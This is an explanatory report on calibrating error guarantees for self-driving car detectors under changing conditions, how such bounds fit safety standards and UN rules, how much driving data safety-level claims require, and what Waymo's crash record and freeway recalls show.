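Total variation also treats a small change in every score as a large shift. If errors vary by only a few centimetres and a sagging camera mount adds ten centimetres to each, the old and new scores may hardly overlap. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance handles this by allowing every score to move by up to a fixed amount and a fixed share of scores to change arbitrarily. Developers add that amount to the threshold and raise the calibration level by that share, apart from a small correction for sample size. For the sagging camera, adding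 ten centimetres to the threshold is enough.

Developers cannot get these numbers from old recordings. An engineer may know from a mount's design how far it can sag at most, but nobody has a similar specification for how pedestrians in a new city behave. Developers could collect data there, but by the zero-failure formula they would need 99 drives to show with 95% confidence that no more than 3% of the new drives are of an unfamiliar kind. Those 99 drives would be more useful as a new calibration set.

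### Generating calibration data for the current traffic

In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues try to keep the remaining shift small. They assume the change depends on something the car can measure, such as traffic density or visibility. A diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic synthetic data, learns how prediction errors vary with this quantity. While driving, the car measures the quantity, generates synthetic errors to match, and uses them to calibrate the circles around other road users. Robust conformal prediction then allows for the difference between synthetic and real errors.

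They tested this in ORCA, a simulator of agents that avoid one another. A car drove along a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. They made ten new environments by raising the agents' speeds slightly and moving their destinations sideways by increasing amounts. They trained the diffusion model on five environments and tested it on the other five. The observable quantity was the agents' average sideways speed over a short initial period. The target was 90% coverage.

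They compared four ways of setting the circles:

- With one fixed set of old data, the car often broke its safety distance when it made a single plan at the start.
- With synthetic data but no robust margin, it still broke the distance in some runs.
- With synthetic data and a margin estimated from test data, coverage met the target in all ten environments and safety was nearly perfect.
- With synthetic data and a margin calculated from the diffusion model's error on a small held-out sample from the new environment, the results were similar.

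Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage had fallen below target, so a low collision rate alone would not show that the circles were valid.

The size of the margin depends on the size of the shift, and Rahaman and colleagues write that nobody can know this without prior knowledge. Both of their estimates use data from the new environment, or from the most similar environments if it has none. Each of the five test environments was next to one the model had trained on, so the simulation does not show how well the method would work in traffic unlike any in the training data.

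Planning took 42 milliseconds per step without synthetic data and up to half a second with 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples. The simulated car moved in steps of an eighth of a second, so the slowest plans would not be ready in time for the next step, although the paper calls the planning feasible in real time.

### Gradual drift

Some changes build up slowly, as when a sensor ages or drivers get used to robotaxis, so recent drives are a better guide than old ones. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) lets developers give each calibration example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed before they see the data. The paper bounds the loss of coverage without assuming anything about how the data arise.

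Let R be the list of all the scores, including the new one, and let Rⁱ be the list after the new example swaps places with calibration example i. If the data are exchangeable, the two lists have the same distribution. Otherwise, let dᵢ be the total variation between them. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ, where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

For independent examples, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation between example i and the new one.

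Suppose a fleet's errors drift so that the drive k places back differs from the upcoming drive by 0.1k percentage points. With 199 drives and equal weights, the bound allows a loss of up to 19.9 points, so the guarantee falls from the 95% target to 75%. If the developers weight the drive k places back by 0.97ᵏ, the maximum loss falls to 6.4 points.

The weighting reduces the effective sample to about 65 drives. The infinite score now has a weight of 3%, and each of the last 13 drives has at least 2%, so the threshold is never below the largest error on those 13 drives. If the developers set all the weights to zero, the bound shows no loss, but the interval is infinite.

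Barber and colleagues point out that their fixed weights do not reduce coverage if nothing has changed, whereas wrongly estimated likelihood ratios can break a guarantee that was valid without them. They also stress that the bound depends on the scores and not on the raw inputs, so new scenery does not weaken it if the errors keep the same distribution.

On records of Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to the target. Barber and colleagues did not need to know the size of the drift, only that older data were probably less relevant. Without knowing the size, however, they could not have predicted the coverage.

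After a sudden change, the bound is useless whatever weights the developers choose, because every old drive is far from the new one. The factor of two also makes the bound weak for a single shift between two stable conditions. For the change from 5% to 30% rain, it allows a loss of 43.5 points, compared with 25 for robust conformal prediction.

### When a new margin changes the data

Recalibration can itself cause a shift, because people react differently to a car that keeps a different distance.

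Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, deal with this for teams of robots. The robots complete a batch of missions with their current safety margin r, and each mission counts as one calibration example. Conformal prediction gives a threshold q for the errors on those missions. Before changing the margin to r′, the researchers need a number κ that limits how much the change can raise the error on any mission:

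new error ≤ old error + κ|r′ − r|.

The new margin is then safe if r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|. Suppose r is 2 metres, q is 1.2 metres and κ is 0.5. The smallest margin that satisfies the condition is 1.47 metres. The robots cannot cut the margin straight to 1.2 metres, because the cut could raise the errors, but they can run another batch of missions at 1.47 metres and try to reduce it further.

If q exceeds the current margin and κ is 1 or more, no new margin meets the condition, because any increase in the margin could raise the errors by at least as much. The robots then return to a cautious starting margin that the method assumes is safe.

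Cherenson and Panagou tested their method only in simulation, on drones and ground robots. In one test, three light and three heavy drones carried a load together, with a margin for errors in the lifting force. The researchers ran five batches of 500 missions and aimed for at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence. Coverage in the final batch was 99.93% for the light drones and 96.11% for the heavy ones. The light drones' margin fell from 1.5 to 0.16 newtons, while the heavy drones' margin fell only to 1.48.

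In another test, mixed teams of drones and ground robots moved in formation around obstacles. The full method kept coverage above 90% over ten updates. With κ set to zero, the method ignored the effect of its own updates. Coverage then fell below the target, and more robots hit obstacles after the first update.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* also recalibrates as behaviour changes, but its guarantee is weaker. According to Cherenson and Panagou, it proves that repeated recalibration converges, not that coverage holds after each update.

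For the load-carrying drones, the researchers could calculate κ from the equations of motion and known limits on the disturbances. For a car among pedestrians, κ would have to be an upper bound, valid on practically every drive, on how strongly people react to a bolder or more timid car, and that bound cannot be calculated from an equation. Each update would also need several hundred new drives with the finished software.

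### Learning from each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, require no knowledge of the shift at all. Their software adjusts the permitted error probability after every prediction. If α is the target and α(t) the value used at time t, then

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where err(t) is 1 if the prediction missed the truth and 0 if it did not. With a target of 5% and a step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.00475 and widens the next interval. Each success raises it by 0.00025, so 19 successes cancel one miss.

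Over T predictions, however the data arise,

|average of err(t) − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT).

The proof depends on α(t) staying within a bounded range. When α(t) drops below 0, the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so α(t) rises again. When it exceeds 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so α(t) falls. The sum of the updates is therefore bounded, and the average error must approach the target.

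If α(t) starts at 5%, the bound after T forecasts is 191/T. After 1,000 forecasts, the error rate may still be up to 19 percentage points from the target. After 10,000, or about 17 minutes at ten forecasts a second, it is within 1.9 points.

Gibbs and Candès applied the method to daily swings in stock prices, with a target coverage of 90%. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, coverage with a fixed α fell far below the target during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version kept coverage over each two-year window close to the target.

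An average error rate can hide a place where the car always fails. Suppose a shuttle drives a loop with 20 junctions and makes one forecast at each. Its forecast is always wrong at the last junction, beside a school, and right at the other 19, so its error rate is exactly 5%. On each loop, the 19 successes raise α(t) by as much as the one miss lowers it, so the shuttle reaches the school with the same threshold every time. The long-run guarantee of 95% coverage holds even though coverage at the school is zero.

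The adjustment can also come too late. Starting from 5%, it takes 11 misses in a row for the interval to become infinite, and an infinite interval is of little help to a planner because it leaves no free path. A larger γ speeds up the adjustment but makes the intervals swing between very wide and very narrow.

Finally, the software has to check whether each prediction was correct. A car can check a forecast a few seconds later by comparing it with where the pedestrian went. But if its detector missed the pedestrian altogether, the software may never record the error, in which case α(t) rises as if the detector had succeeded.

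Several planners, including one by Dixit and colleagues (2023), use adaptive conformal prediction to resize the regions around other road users. Rahaman and colleagues object that such planners guarantee safety only on average over time. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) also calls the guarantee weaker, but adds that the methods that tolerate limited departures from exchangeability become unreliable when a shift is large, sudden and unknown.

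### Raising the alarm

Software can also test during operation whether the data still look exchangeable. These tests work like a series of bets against exchangeability, and if the bets keep winning, exchangeability has probably failed. Barber and colleagues trace this work to Vovk and others, who used it to build methods for detecting sudden changes.

A simplified version tests only whether a threshold still has an error rate of at most 5%. The software starts with a stake of 1. After each drive, it multiplies the stake by 2.8 if the error exceeded the threshold and by 0.905 if it did not. It raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. If the true error rate is 5% or less, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

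Three misses in a row at the start are enough to trigger the alarm, since 2.8³ is about 22, so it would quickly reveal a camera knocked out of position. In the rain example, where the error rate rises to 14%, the alarm takes roughly 50 drives to sound, and about seven of those drives exceed the threshold.

A long period of success makes the test slower. After 100 drives without a miss, the stake has shrunk to about 0.00005, and it would take 13 misses in a row to bring it up to 20. Developers can restart the stake regularly, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

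The alarm does not correct the threshold, and like adaptive conformal inference, it requires the true outcome after each prediction. It is useful only if the car or its operator has a safe response ready, such as slowing down or withdrawing the fleet from that area.

### Known, bounded and unforeseen changes

A company that plans to expand its night service knows what will change. If it has enough night drives, it should calibrate on them separately, and if it has only a few, it can reweight them. Either way, it keeps a guarantee for the next drive, as long as the new night drives resemble the recorded ones.

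Robust conformal prediction is convincing when the limit on the shift comes from engineering, as with the camera mount. When the limit is a guess about human behaviour, the guarantee depends on that guess being right. Weighting recent drives more heavily is a sensible precaution against slow drift, but it gives a definite numerical guarantee only if the developers can also limit how fast conditions drift.

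No method in this section protects the next drive against an unforeseen change. Adaptive conformal inference brings the average error back to its target, and a test of exchangeability can alert the operator to a change, but both work only after errors have occurred on the road.

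## How do these guarantees compare with what safety standards ask for?

A calibrated threshold can limit the share of pedestrians that a detector misses, but a manufacturer has to show that the whole car is safe enough. Much of that work goes into a safety case, a structured and evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Five sets of standards and rules matter most here.

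| Document | What it covers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hardware and software that malfunction | Hazard ratings, hardware failure rates, a rigorous development process |
| ISO 21448 | Harm from a system that works as built | Analysis and tests of triggering conditions, validation results |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI elements in road vehicles | Safety requirements, data checks, tests, an assurance argument |
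| UL 4600 | Autonomous products as a whole | A safety case |
| UN rules of June 2026 | Automated driving systems | A safety case, an audited safety management system, in-service monitoring |

### Broken parts and faulty software

Under ISO 26262, engineers first list vehicle-level hazards, such as full braking on a motorway for no reason. They rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people (severity), how often the car is in the relevant situation (exposure) and how well the driver or others could avoid the harm (controllability). These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding).

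The standard gives numerical targets for hardware. At ASIL D, random hardware failures that would cause the hazard should occur less than once per 100 million hours of operation. Engineers can estimate such rates because chips and connectors break at random, and manufacturers have records of how often they break.

A software bug produces the same wrong result in every car that receives the same input. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, point out that ISO 26262 includes no explicit estimate of the probability of software failure. The standard instead assumes that a rigorous enough development process reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The evidence consists of reviews, coding rules and tests, with stricter requirements at higher integrity levels.

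Such evidence is less informative for a neural network. A test that runs every line of code can confirm that the arithmetic works, but what the network has learned is in its parameters.

### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448 covers harm that can occur without a bug or a broken part, such as when a detector overlooks a person in a dark coat. The Tempe crash is an example, since Uber's software was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

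ISO 21448 requires developers to evaluate how the system responds to triggering conditions. It also uses several kinds of target, which *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* sets out. An acceptance criterion represents the absence of unreasonable risk, for example at most one serious pedestrian injury in ten million hours. Developers use a validation target, such as a number of test hours without an injury, to argue that they meet this criterion. Engineers can also derive performance targets for single elements from the acceptance criterion, for example that the detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians. A distribution-free guarantee fits most naturally with a performance target of this kind.

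Patel and Jung note that the standard's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment. The example does not cover other environments.

EU law makes a similar distinction between faults and other causes of harm. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) counts false and missed detections among the hazards that can arise without a system fault. In its 2022 wording, risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A detector's miss rate alone is not enough to make that comparison.

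### From a stop sign to a test score

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, December 2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI elements. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on acceptably low risk, so developers build an assurance argument for their own project. Hazard analysis is outside the document's scope and remains part of the vehicle-level work.

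*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, works through the example of a camera system that detects stop signs. Engineers first analyse the vehicle to determine how many missed signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles. They divide this by the number of signs the car is likely to meet over that distance to get the permitted probability of missing any one sign. They then consider how many frames show each sign, how many detections the car needs before it reacts, and its stopping distance. The resulting requirement is that the detector must correctly detect stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.

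Counting frames instead of signs matters because a detector can meet the 95% requirement and still miss some signs completely. A car travelling at 20 metres per second takes four seconds to cover 80 metres, which gives the detector 40 frames at ten frames a second. If the detector misses two scattered frames for every sign, it meets the requirement and the car has 38 chances to react to each one. It also meets the requirement if it misses one sign in 20 in all 40 frames and detects the rest perfectly, but the car may then drive straight past the missed sign. Developers could avoid this by calibrating on whole signs and counting a failure whenever the detector does not recognise a sign in enough frames before the car has to brake.

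Hawkins adds a requirement on false detections, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind, and another that position be accurate to 1.2 metres. The example then combines the three requirements into one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Hawkins acknowledges that developers must show that this threshold satisfies all three. A method such as *Learn then Test* could instead limit each kind of error separately, which would keep the link to the hazards clearer.

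In the example, the developers use about 52,000 images from German roads to build a detector for British roads. They remove signs that do not exist in Britain, balance the number of images per type of sign, and add synthetic rain, fog and glare. People outside the development team then assemble a verification set with extra images of difficult conditions, such as fog combined with low light and a partly hidden sign. The chosen network's score stays above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. This result comes from a tool that provides both test and formal verification evidence.

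These steps help developers find weaknesses, but they make the images unrepresentative of ordinary British driving. A distribution-free bound for British roads would need another sample, recorded there with none of these steps applied. The verification set would still help show how the detector performs in fog, which an ordinary sample might contain little of.

### Safety cases and the UN rules

UL 4600, first published by the US standards organisation UL in 2020, centres the assessment on the safety case. It lists topics that the case must address but doesn't prescribe a design or a pass mark. Developers must also track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show if a claim in the case had stopped being true.

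The UN's forum for vehicle regulations took a similar approach in June 2026, when it adopted two closely related texts. Countries, including the US, can incorporate all or part of Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into their own law. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, entry into force was expected within about a month. However, a legal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives member countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object to Regulation 185, which fails if more than a fifth of them do. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

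According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, the draft global regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, a set of company processes that covers the vehicle from development to use on the road, with regular internal and external audits. Manufacturers must also write a safety case and support it with simulation, track tests and real-world tests. After launch, they must monitor their vehicles and report safety-relevant events. The draft requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but it contains no quantitative performance requirements.

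The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this benchmark, without favouring any approach. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, objected to this part of the draft, arguing that comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria for measuring it. In its 2024 survey of 2,130 US adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver. A limit on missed pedestrians could form part of such a test.

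### Following one claim through a safety case

A manufacturer's safety case has a top-level claim that the car poses no unreasonable risk within its operational design domain. This rests on a claim about each hazard, including a collision with a pedestrian the car failed to detect. The guarantee "the detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians in this domain" would support part of the claim about that hazard. The evidence for the guarantee would be the calibration data, the calculation, and reasons to believe that the data resemble future driving and that the labels are correct.

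To make the wording precise enough to check, the manufacturer must state how early a detection has to come to count and what the 1% is a share of. For example, a detector might find every pedestrian on 90 quiet drives with one pedestrian each, but miss five of the 100 pedestrians on each of ten busy drives. The average share missed per drive is 0.5%, within the limit, but the detector has missed 50 of 1,090 pedestrians, or 4.6%. Conformal risk control applied to the share missed per drive would limit only the per-drive average.

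Even a correct limit on the share of all pedestrians covers many people who were never in danger. If one pedestrian in 200 steps into the car's path, a detector could miss every one of those and still miss only 0.5% of pedestrians overall. In general, for any group of pedestrians,

P(missed, given the group) ≤ 1% / (the group's share of all pedestrians).

If 5% of pedestrians appear in rain, the claim can hold even if the detector misses up to 20% of those pedestrians. The analysis of triggering conditions has to come before calibration because it identifies the groups that need their own limits, such as people in the car's path, people in rain and wheelchair users.

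Suppose the manufacturer now has a 1% limit for people in the car's path. To estimate harm, it needs three more numbers: how often someone is in the path (N), the chance that nothing else prevents a collision after a miss (b), and the chance that a collision causes serious injury (s). The rate of serious injuries from missed pedestrians is then at most

N × 1% × b × s.

With one such encounter every ten hours, b at 5% and s at 20%, this gives one serious injury per 100,000 hours. If the acceptance criterion is one in ten million hours, that rate is 100 times too high. The manufacturer could lower the detector's limit to 0.01%, though demonstrating this would take far more data. It could also improve the rest of the car, or make the car drive more slowly to reduce severity.

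The detector's calibration provides none of these other numbers. Exposure has to come from records of where and how much the fleet drives. Consumer Reports similarly considers crash reports uninformative without the number of miles driven.

The value of b is especially easy to get wrong because it depends on failures that occur together. Suppose a radar-based backup fails to stop the car for 5% of the people in its path. If its failures are independent of the detector's, both systems fail for 0.05% of people. But if both tend to fail on wet nights, the backup may fail for everyone the detector misses, so both fail for the full 1% that the detector misses. That would raise the injury rate to one per 5,000 hours, even though each system's error rate stays the same.

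Patel and Jung treat a detector test as a result about the detector alone, not as a classification of which scenarios are safe, because tracking and planning also affect the outcome. If a test shows that a detector breaks its limit in some condition, they suggest that the supplier calibrate for that condition, or that the manufacturer restrict the operating domain or add protection elsewhere in the car. If there is too little data to decide, the manufacturer should treat the condition as unverified. ISO/PAS 8800 likewise requires developers to tell those responsible for the larger system when an AI system meets its requirements for only part of its inputs.

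The 1% claim also needs a companion limit on false alarms, since a detector that reports pedestrians everywhere would satisfy it.

### When the software changes

After an update, the manufacturer has to recalibrate the detector and check whether the old values of b and N still apply, because a planner that drives faster or closer to the kerb changes both. ISO/PAS 8800 has clauses on periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument and on retraining, revalidating and reapproving AI systems.

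Regulators are still discussing how much of this work an authority should repeat. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" to the UN's vehicle experts. GlobalAutoRegs describes it as a way to regulate data, model development and changes through company processes, without reapproving each model update. This would suit frequent updates, but the authority would depend on the manufacturer to notice when an old bound no longer applies.

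In-service monitoring can help. A car cannot log a pedestrian it never detected, but it can record hard braking, near misses and crashes. The European Commission has tested such indicators on a research dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision with an AUROC of 0.832. These indicators can show that something has gone wrong, but engineers would still have to label recordings to learn whether the detector's miss rate had risen.

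### The number that software standards lack

Kaindl and Kramer argue that bounds on the error of learned components could make safety verification stronger than it is now for ordinary software. Safety engineers already work with probabilities for hardware, and a tolerable hazard rate limits how often a hazard may occur. Developers would bound the network's error probability, work out how much its errors contribute to a hazard, and check that the total stays below the tolerable rate. If the bound is too high, they would add training data and try again.

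ISO 26262's treatment of software supports part of this argument. If regulators accept ordinary code without any estimate of its failure probability, it would be odd to reject a learned component because its error rate is known and above zero. Kaindl and Kramer mention one statistical method for ordinary software, in an informative annex to IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard from which ISO 26262 descends. The method relies on records of previous use and applies only if the software is completely unchanged. A bound from a calibration set does not require previous use.

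In 2020, the proposal also had a weakness that matters less today. Kaindl and Kramer were considering bounds calculated from a network's training data and complexity, which they acknowledged could still be orders of magnitude away from the measured error. Conformal methods and binomial tests use data separate from the training set, so a larger network does not loosen the bound.

The repeated cycle of training and testing is harder to defend. Kaindl and Kramer recognise that adding rare cases to the training data can make it differ from the test data. If the bound is calculated on separate data, developers would need fresh data for each attempt, or a calculation that accounts for several attempts.

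Kaindl and Kramer also compare driving contexts with temperature, which affects how often hardware fails. Engineers can test hardware along a temperature scale, but they have no such scale for the ways a street can be unusual, so they cannot be sure they have tested the whole range.

### Why a bound cannot replace hazard analysis

The opposite position is that a limit on average error cannot replace hazard analysis, however tight the limit is. The stop-sign example supports this, because its numerical requirement comes from an analysis of missed signs, stopping distances and rear-end collisions. Without that analysis, nobody would know whether 95% of frames was strict enough or whether frames were the right thing to count.

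A bound also limits only the errors that developers have chosen to measure. In the Tempe case, developers could have calibrated how accurately the software located pedestrians at crosswalks without discovering that its design didn't account for people crossing elsewhere. An engineer might have found this problem without collecting any data, by asking what would happen if someone crossed in the middle of the block.

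Hazard analysis, however, can miss situations that nobody thinks of. A large random sample of drives will include such situations roughly as often as they occur on the road, and if one of them makes the detector miss a pedestrian, the miss raises the measured error rate. Developers also need data to find out how often the car fails in the situations engineers have identified, because hazard analysis doesn't measure this.

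The two positions are less opposed than they appear, because Kaindl and Kramer would themselves calculate a network's contribution to a hazard, but only after engineers understand how the network's errors cause it. A bound can then replace a developer's judgement that the detector is "good enough" with a number that others can check, though people must still work out which errors matter and how many are acceptable.

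### Would a regulator accept a conformal bound?

None of the clause headings in ISO/PAS 8800 names conformal prediction or risk control, but a developer could present a bound from either method under the clauses on uncertainty, on metrics and thresholds, or on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. Hawkins does not use conformal methods in the stop-sign example. Sidley does not mention them, and neither does NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), in which the US road safety regulator lists the main parts of the draft UN rules. An authority may still have accepted a conformal bound, since a manufacturer could include one in a safety case without publishing it.

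The UN rules don't require a particular method, so a manufacturer may submit a conformal bound as evidence, but the authority doesn't have to find it convincing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. The risk is greatest in the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Given the scores, an outside assessor could repeat the calculation behind a conformal bound in minutes, but would find it harder to check how the manufacturer chose its calibration drives, whether it had already used them to select the software, and whether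 they resemble driving in the planned service.

End-to-end systems may have no detector output to which the 1% claim could apply. In October 2026, Japan asked the UN group to consider whether such systems need their own requirements, citing the difficulty of seeing how they reach decisions and finding the cause of an accident. GlobalAutoRegs lists the subject on the agenda for a meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, along with ways to assess safety under ISO 21448 and the benchmark of the competent and careful driver.

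## How much driving data would a safety-level guarantee need?

In the pedestrian example, a 1% limit on missed people allowed 100 times too many serious injuries, so the limit would need to be 0.01%. Demonstrating that takes about 100 times as much data. The table gives the data required for four error rates. Each data point is a five-mile drive, and the last column converts the second column into miles.

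| Permitted error rate | Drives without a failure, 95% confidence | Smallest calibration set with a finite conformal threshold | Miles without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 99 | 1,495 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 999 | 14,975 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 9,999 | 149,780 |
| 1 in 100 million | 299,573,226 | 99,999,999 | 1.5 billion |

The second column uses the formula for test drives without a failure, which gives roughly three divided by the error rate, because a fleet expected to have three failures will have none about 5% of the time. The conformal requirement is only a third as large because its guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets. With a calibration set of the smallest possible size, the true error rate exceeds the permitted one about 37% of the time.

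Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). At that pace, it would take about ten hours to complete the 29,956 rides in the third row and more than 11 years to complete those in the last row. Someone also has to check every drive for failures, which is easy for crashes but slow work for pedestrians that the detector missed.

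### From frames to miles

Detector error rates are usually given per frame, while accident rates are given per mile. A detector that processes ten frames a second handles 36,000 an hour, so a 1% error rate means 360 wrong frames an hour. The next table converts this rate and two rates for human drivers to common units, assuming an average speed of 25 mph. The human rates are US figures for 2013 from *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study.

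| Event | Per frame | Per five-mile drive | Per hour | Per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector wrong in 1% of frames | 1 in 100 | 72 | 360 | 14 |
| Reported injury, human drivers | 1 in 1.9 billion | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 52,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Death, human drivers | 1 in 132 billion | 1 in 18 million | 1 in 3.7 million | 1 in 92 million |

One error per 100 million miles is close to the death rate in human driving, but one error per 100 million frames is about one error every 69,000 miles.

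### Why a wrong frame is seldom a crash

A detector that is wrong in 1% of frames makes errors more than a billion times as often as human drivers have fatal accidents. Most of those errors do no harm. A missed person may be on the far pavement, or the detector may find them a tenth of a second later, when a car at 25 mph has moved 1.1 metres. Tracking software can also keep track of a person through a short gap in detection. Kaindl and Kramer therefore distinguish an error, which is a single wrong answer, from a failure, in which the component can no longer do its job.

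Errors are most dangerous in long runs, which are far more common than they would be if errors in successive frames were independent. At 10 frames a second, someone walking at 1.4 metres a second moves only 14 centimetres between frames. Their clothing, the background and the light barely change, so whatever hid them in one frame probably hides them in the next.

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing that person in ten given frames in a row would be 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. Suppose instead that after each miss, the detector misses the next frame too with probability 90%. The chance is then

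0.01 × 0.9⁹ = 0.4%,

or about one in 260. As with the stop signs, the error rate per frame hides the difference, so developers have to count whole encounters, each of which supplies one unit for the first table instead of dozens.

### Multiplying the error rates of two sensors

Suppose a camera system and a radar each miss a person on one drive in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the person on one drive in 100 million. Testing each sensor on 29,956 drives would then seem to replace testing them together on 300 million.

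The multiplication is valid only if the radar fails no more often when the camera has failed than at other times. The radar backup that failed on the same wet nights as the detector did not meet this condition. To justify multiplying, developers would have to show that the radar fails in at most one in 10,000 of the cases in which the camera fails. By the first table, this requires 29,956 camera failures, which would take about 300 million drives to collect at one failure per 10,000 drives. The second sensor is still worth having, since both can't fail together more often than the better one fails. But data alone can't support a claim of one in 100 million, which needs a physical argument for why the two sensors fail for different reasons.

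### The 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock's study is the usual reference for how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They used the same zero-failure formula, treating each mile as an independent trial. US roads had 32,719 deaths in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than this, self-driving cars would have to drive ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

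That is the most favourable case, because it assumes nobody dies. By the same reasoning, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also considered two harder tasks. Estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths. Showing that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one is safer would take 5 billion miles, and the test would still have only a 50% chance of detecting the difference. Their formula gives about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance.

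Injuries are easier to study because they happen about 70 times as often as deaths. Less than 4 million miles of driving without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is below that of human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". At the time, Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. One fleet has since come close to the 275 million miles on public roads without a human driver. But Kalra and Paddock objected to relying on test drives before release, and nobody could have driven that far with safety drivers first.

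### What Waymo's record establishes

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from more than 220 million through March (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. The comparison below is with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas and includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
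|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These rates amount to about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023, and three serious ones where they would have had about 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain gaps this large. The choice of benchmark is a larger source of doubt. Waymo adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but lacks the data to adjust for time of day. It also raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police, but does not do so for serious crashes, where the gap is proportionally even wider.

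Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, used another method in *Rise of the machines*. They read the descriptions of 977 incidents that companies had reported to the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the 736 eligible crashes clearly or possibly warranted a call. On this measure, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers. The judgements are subjective and the mileage data come from Waymo, but the result is consistent with the earlier evidence.

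Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to draw a separate conclusion about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even no deaths over that distance would only just count as evidence of a lower death rate.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. Waymo began taking passengers on Californian freeways in November 2025. The June 2026 recall followed one entry into a construction zone on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo paused its freeway rides, made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July.

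The problem then came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California barred the driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo still had no final fix at the end of November.

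None of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or injury, so none of them would change a crash rate. A car that drives past cones towards a road crew is dangerous even if it hits no one, but a table of crashes would leave that incident out.

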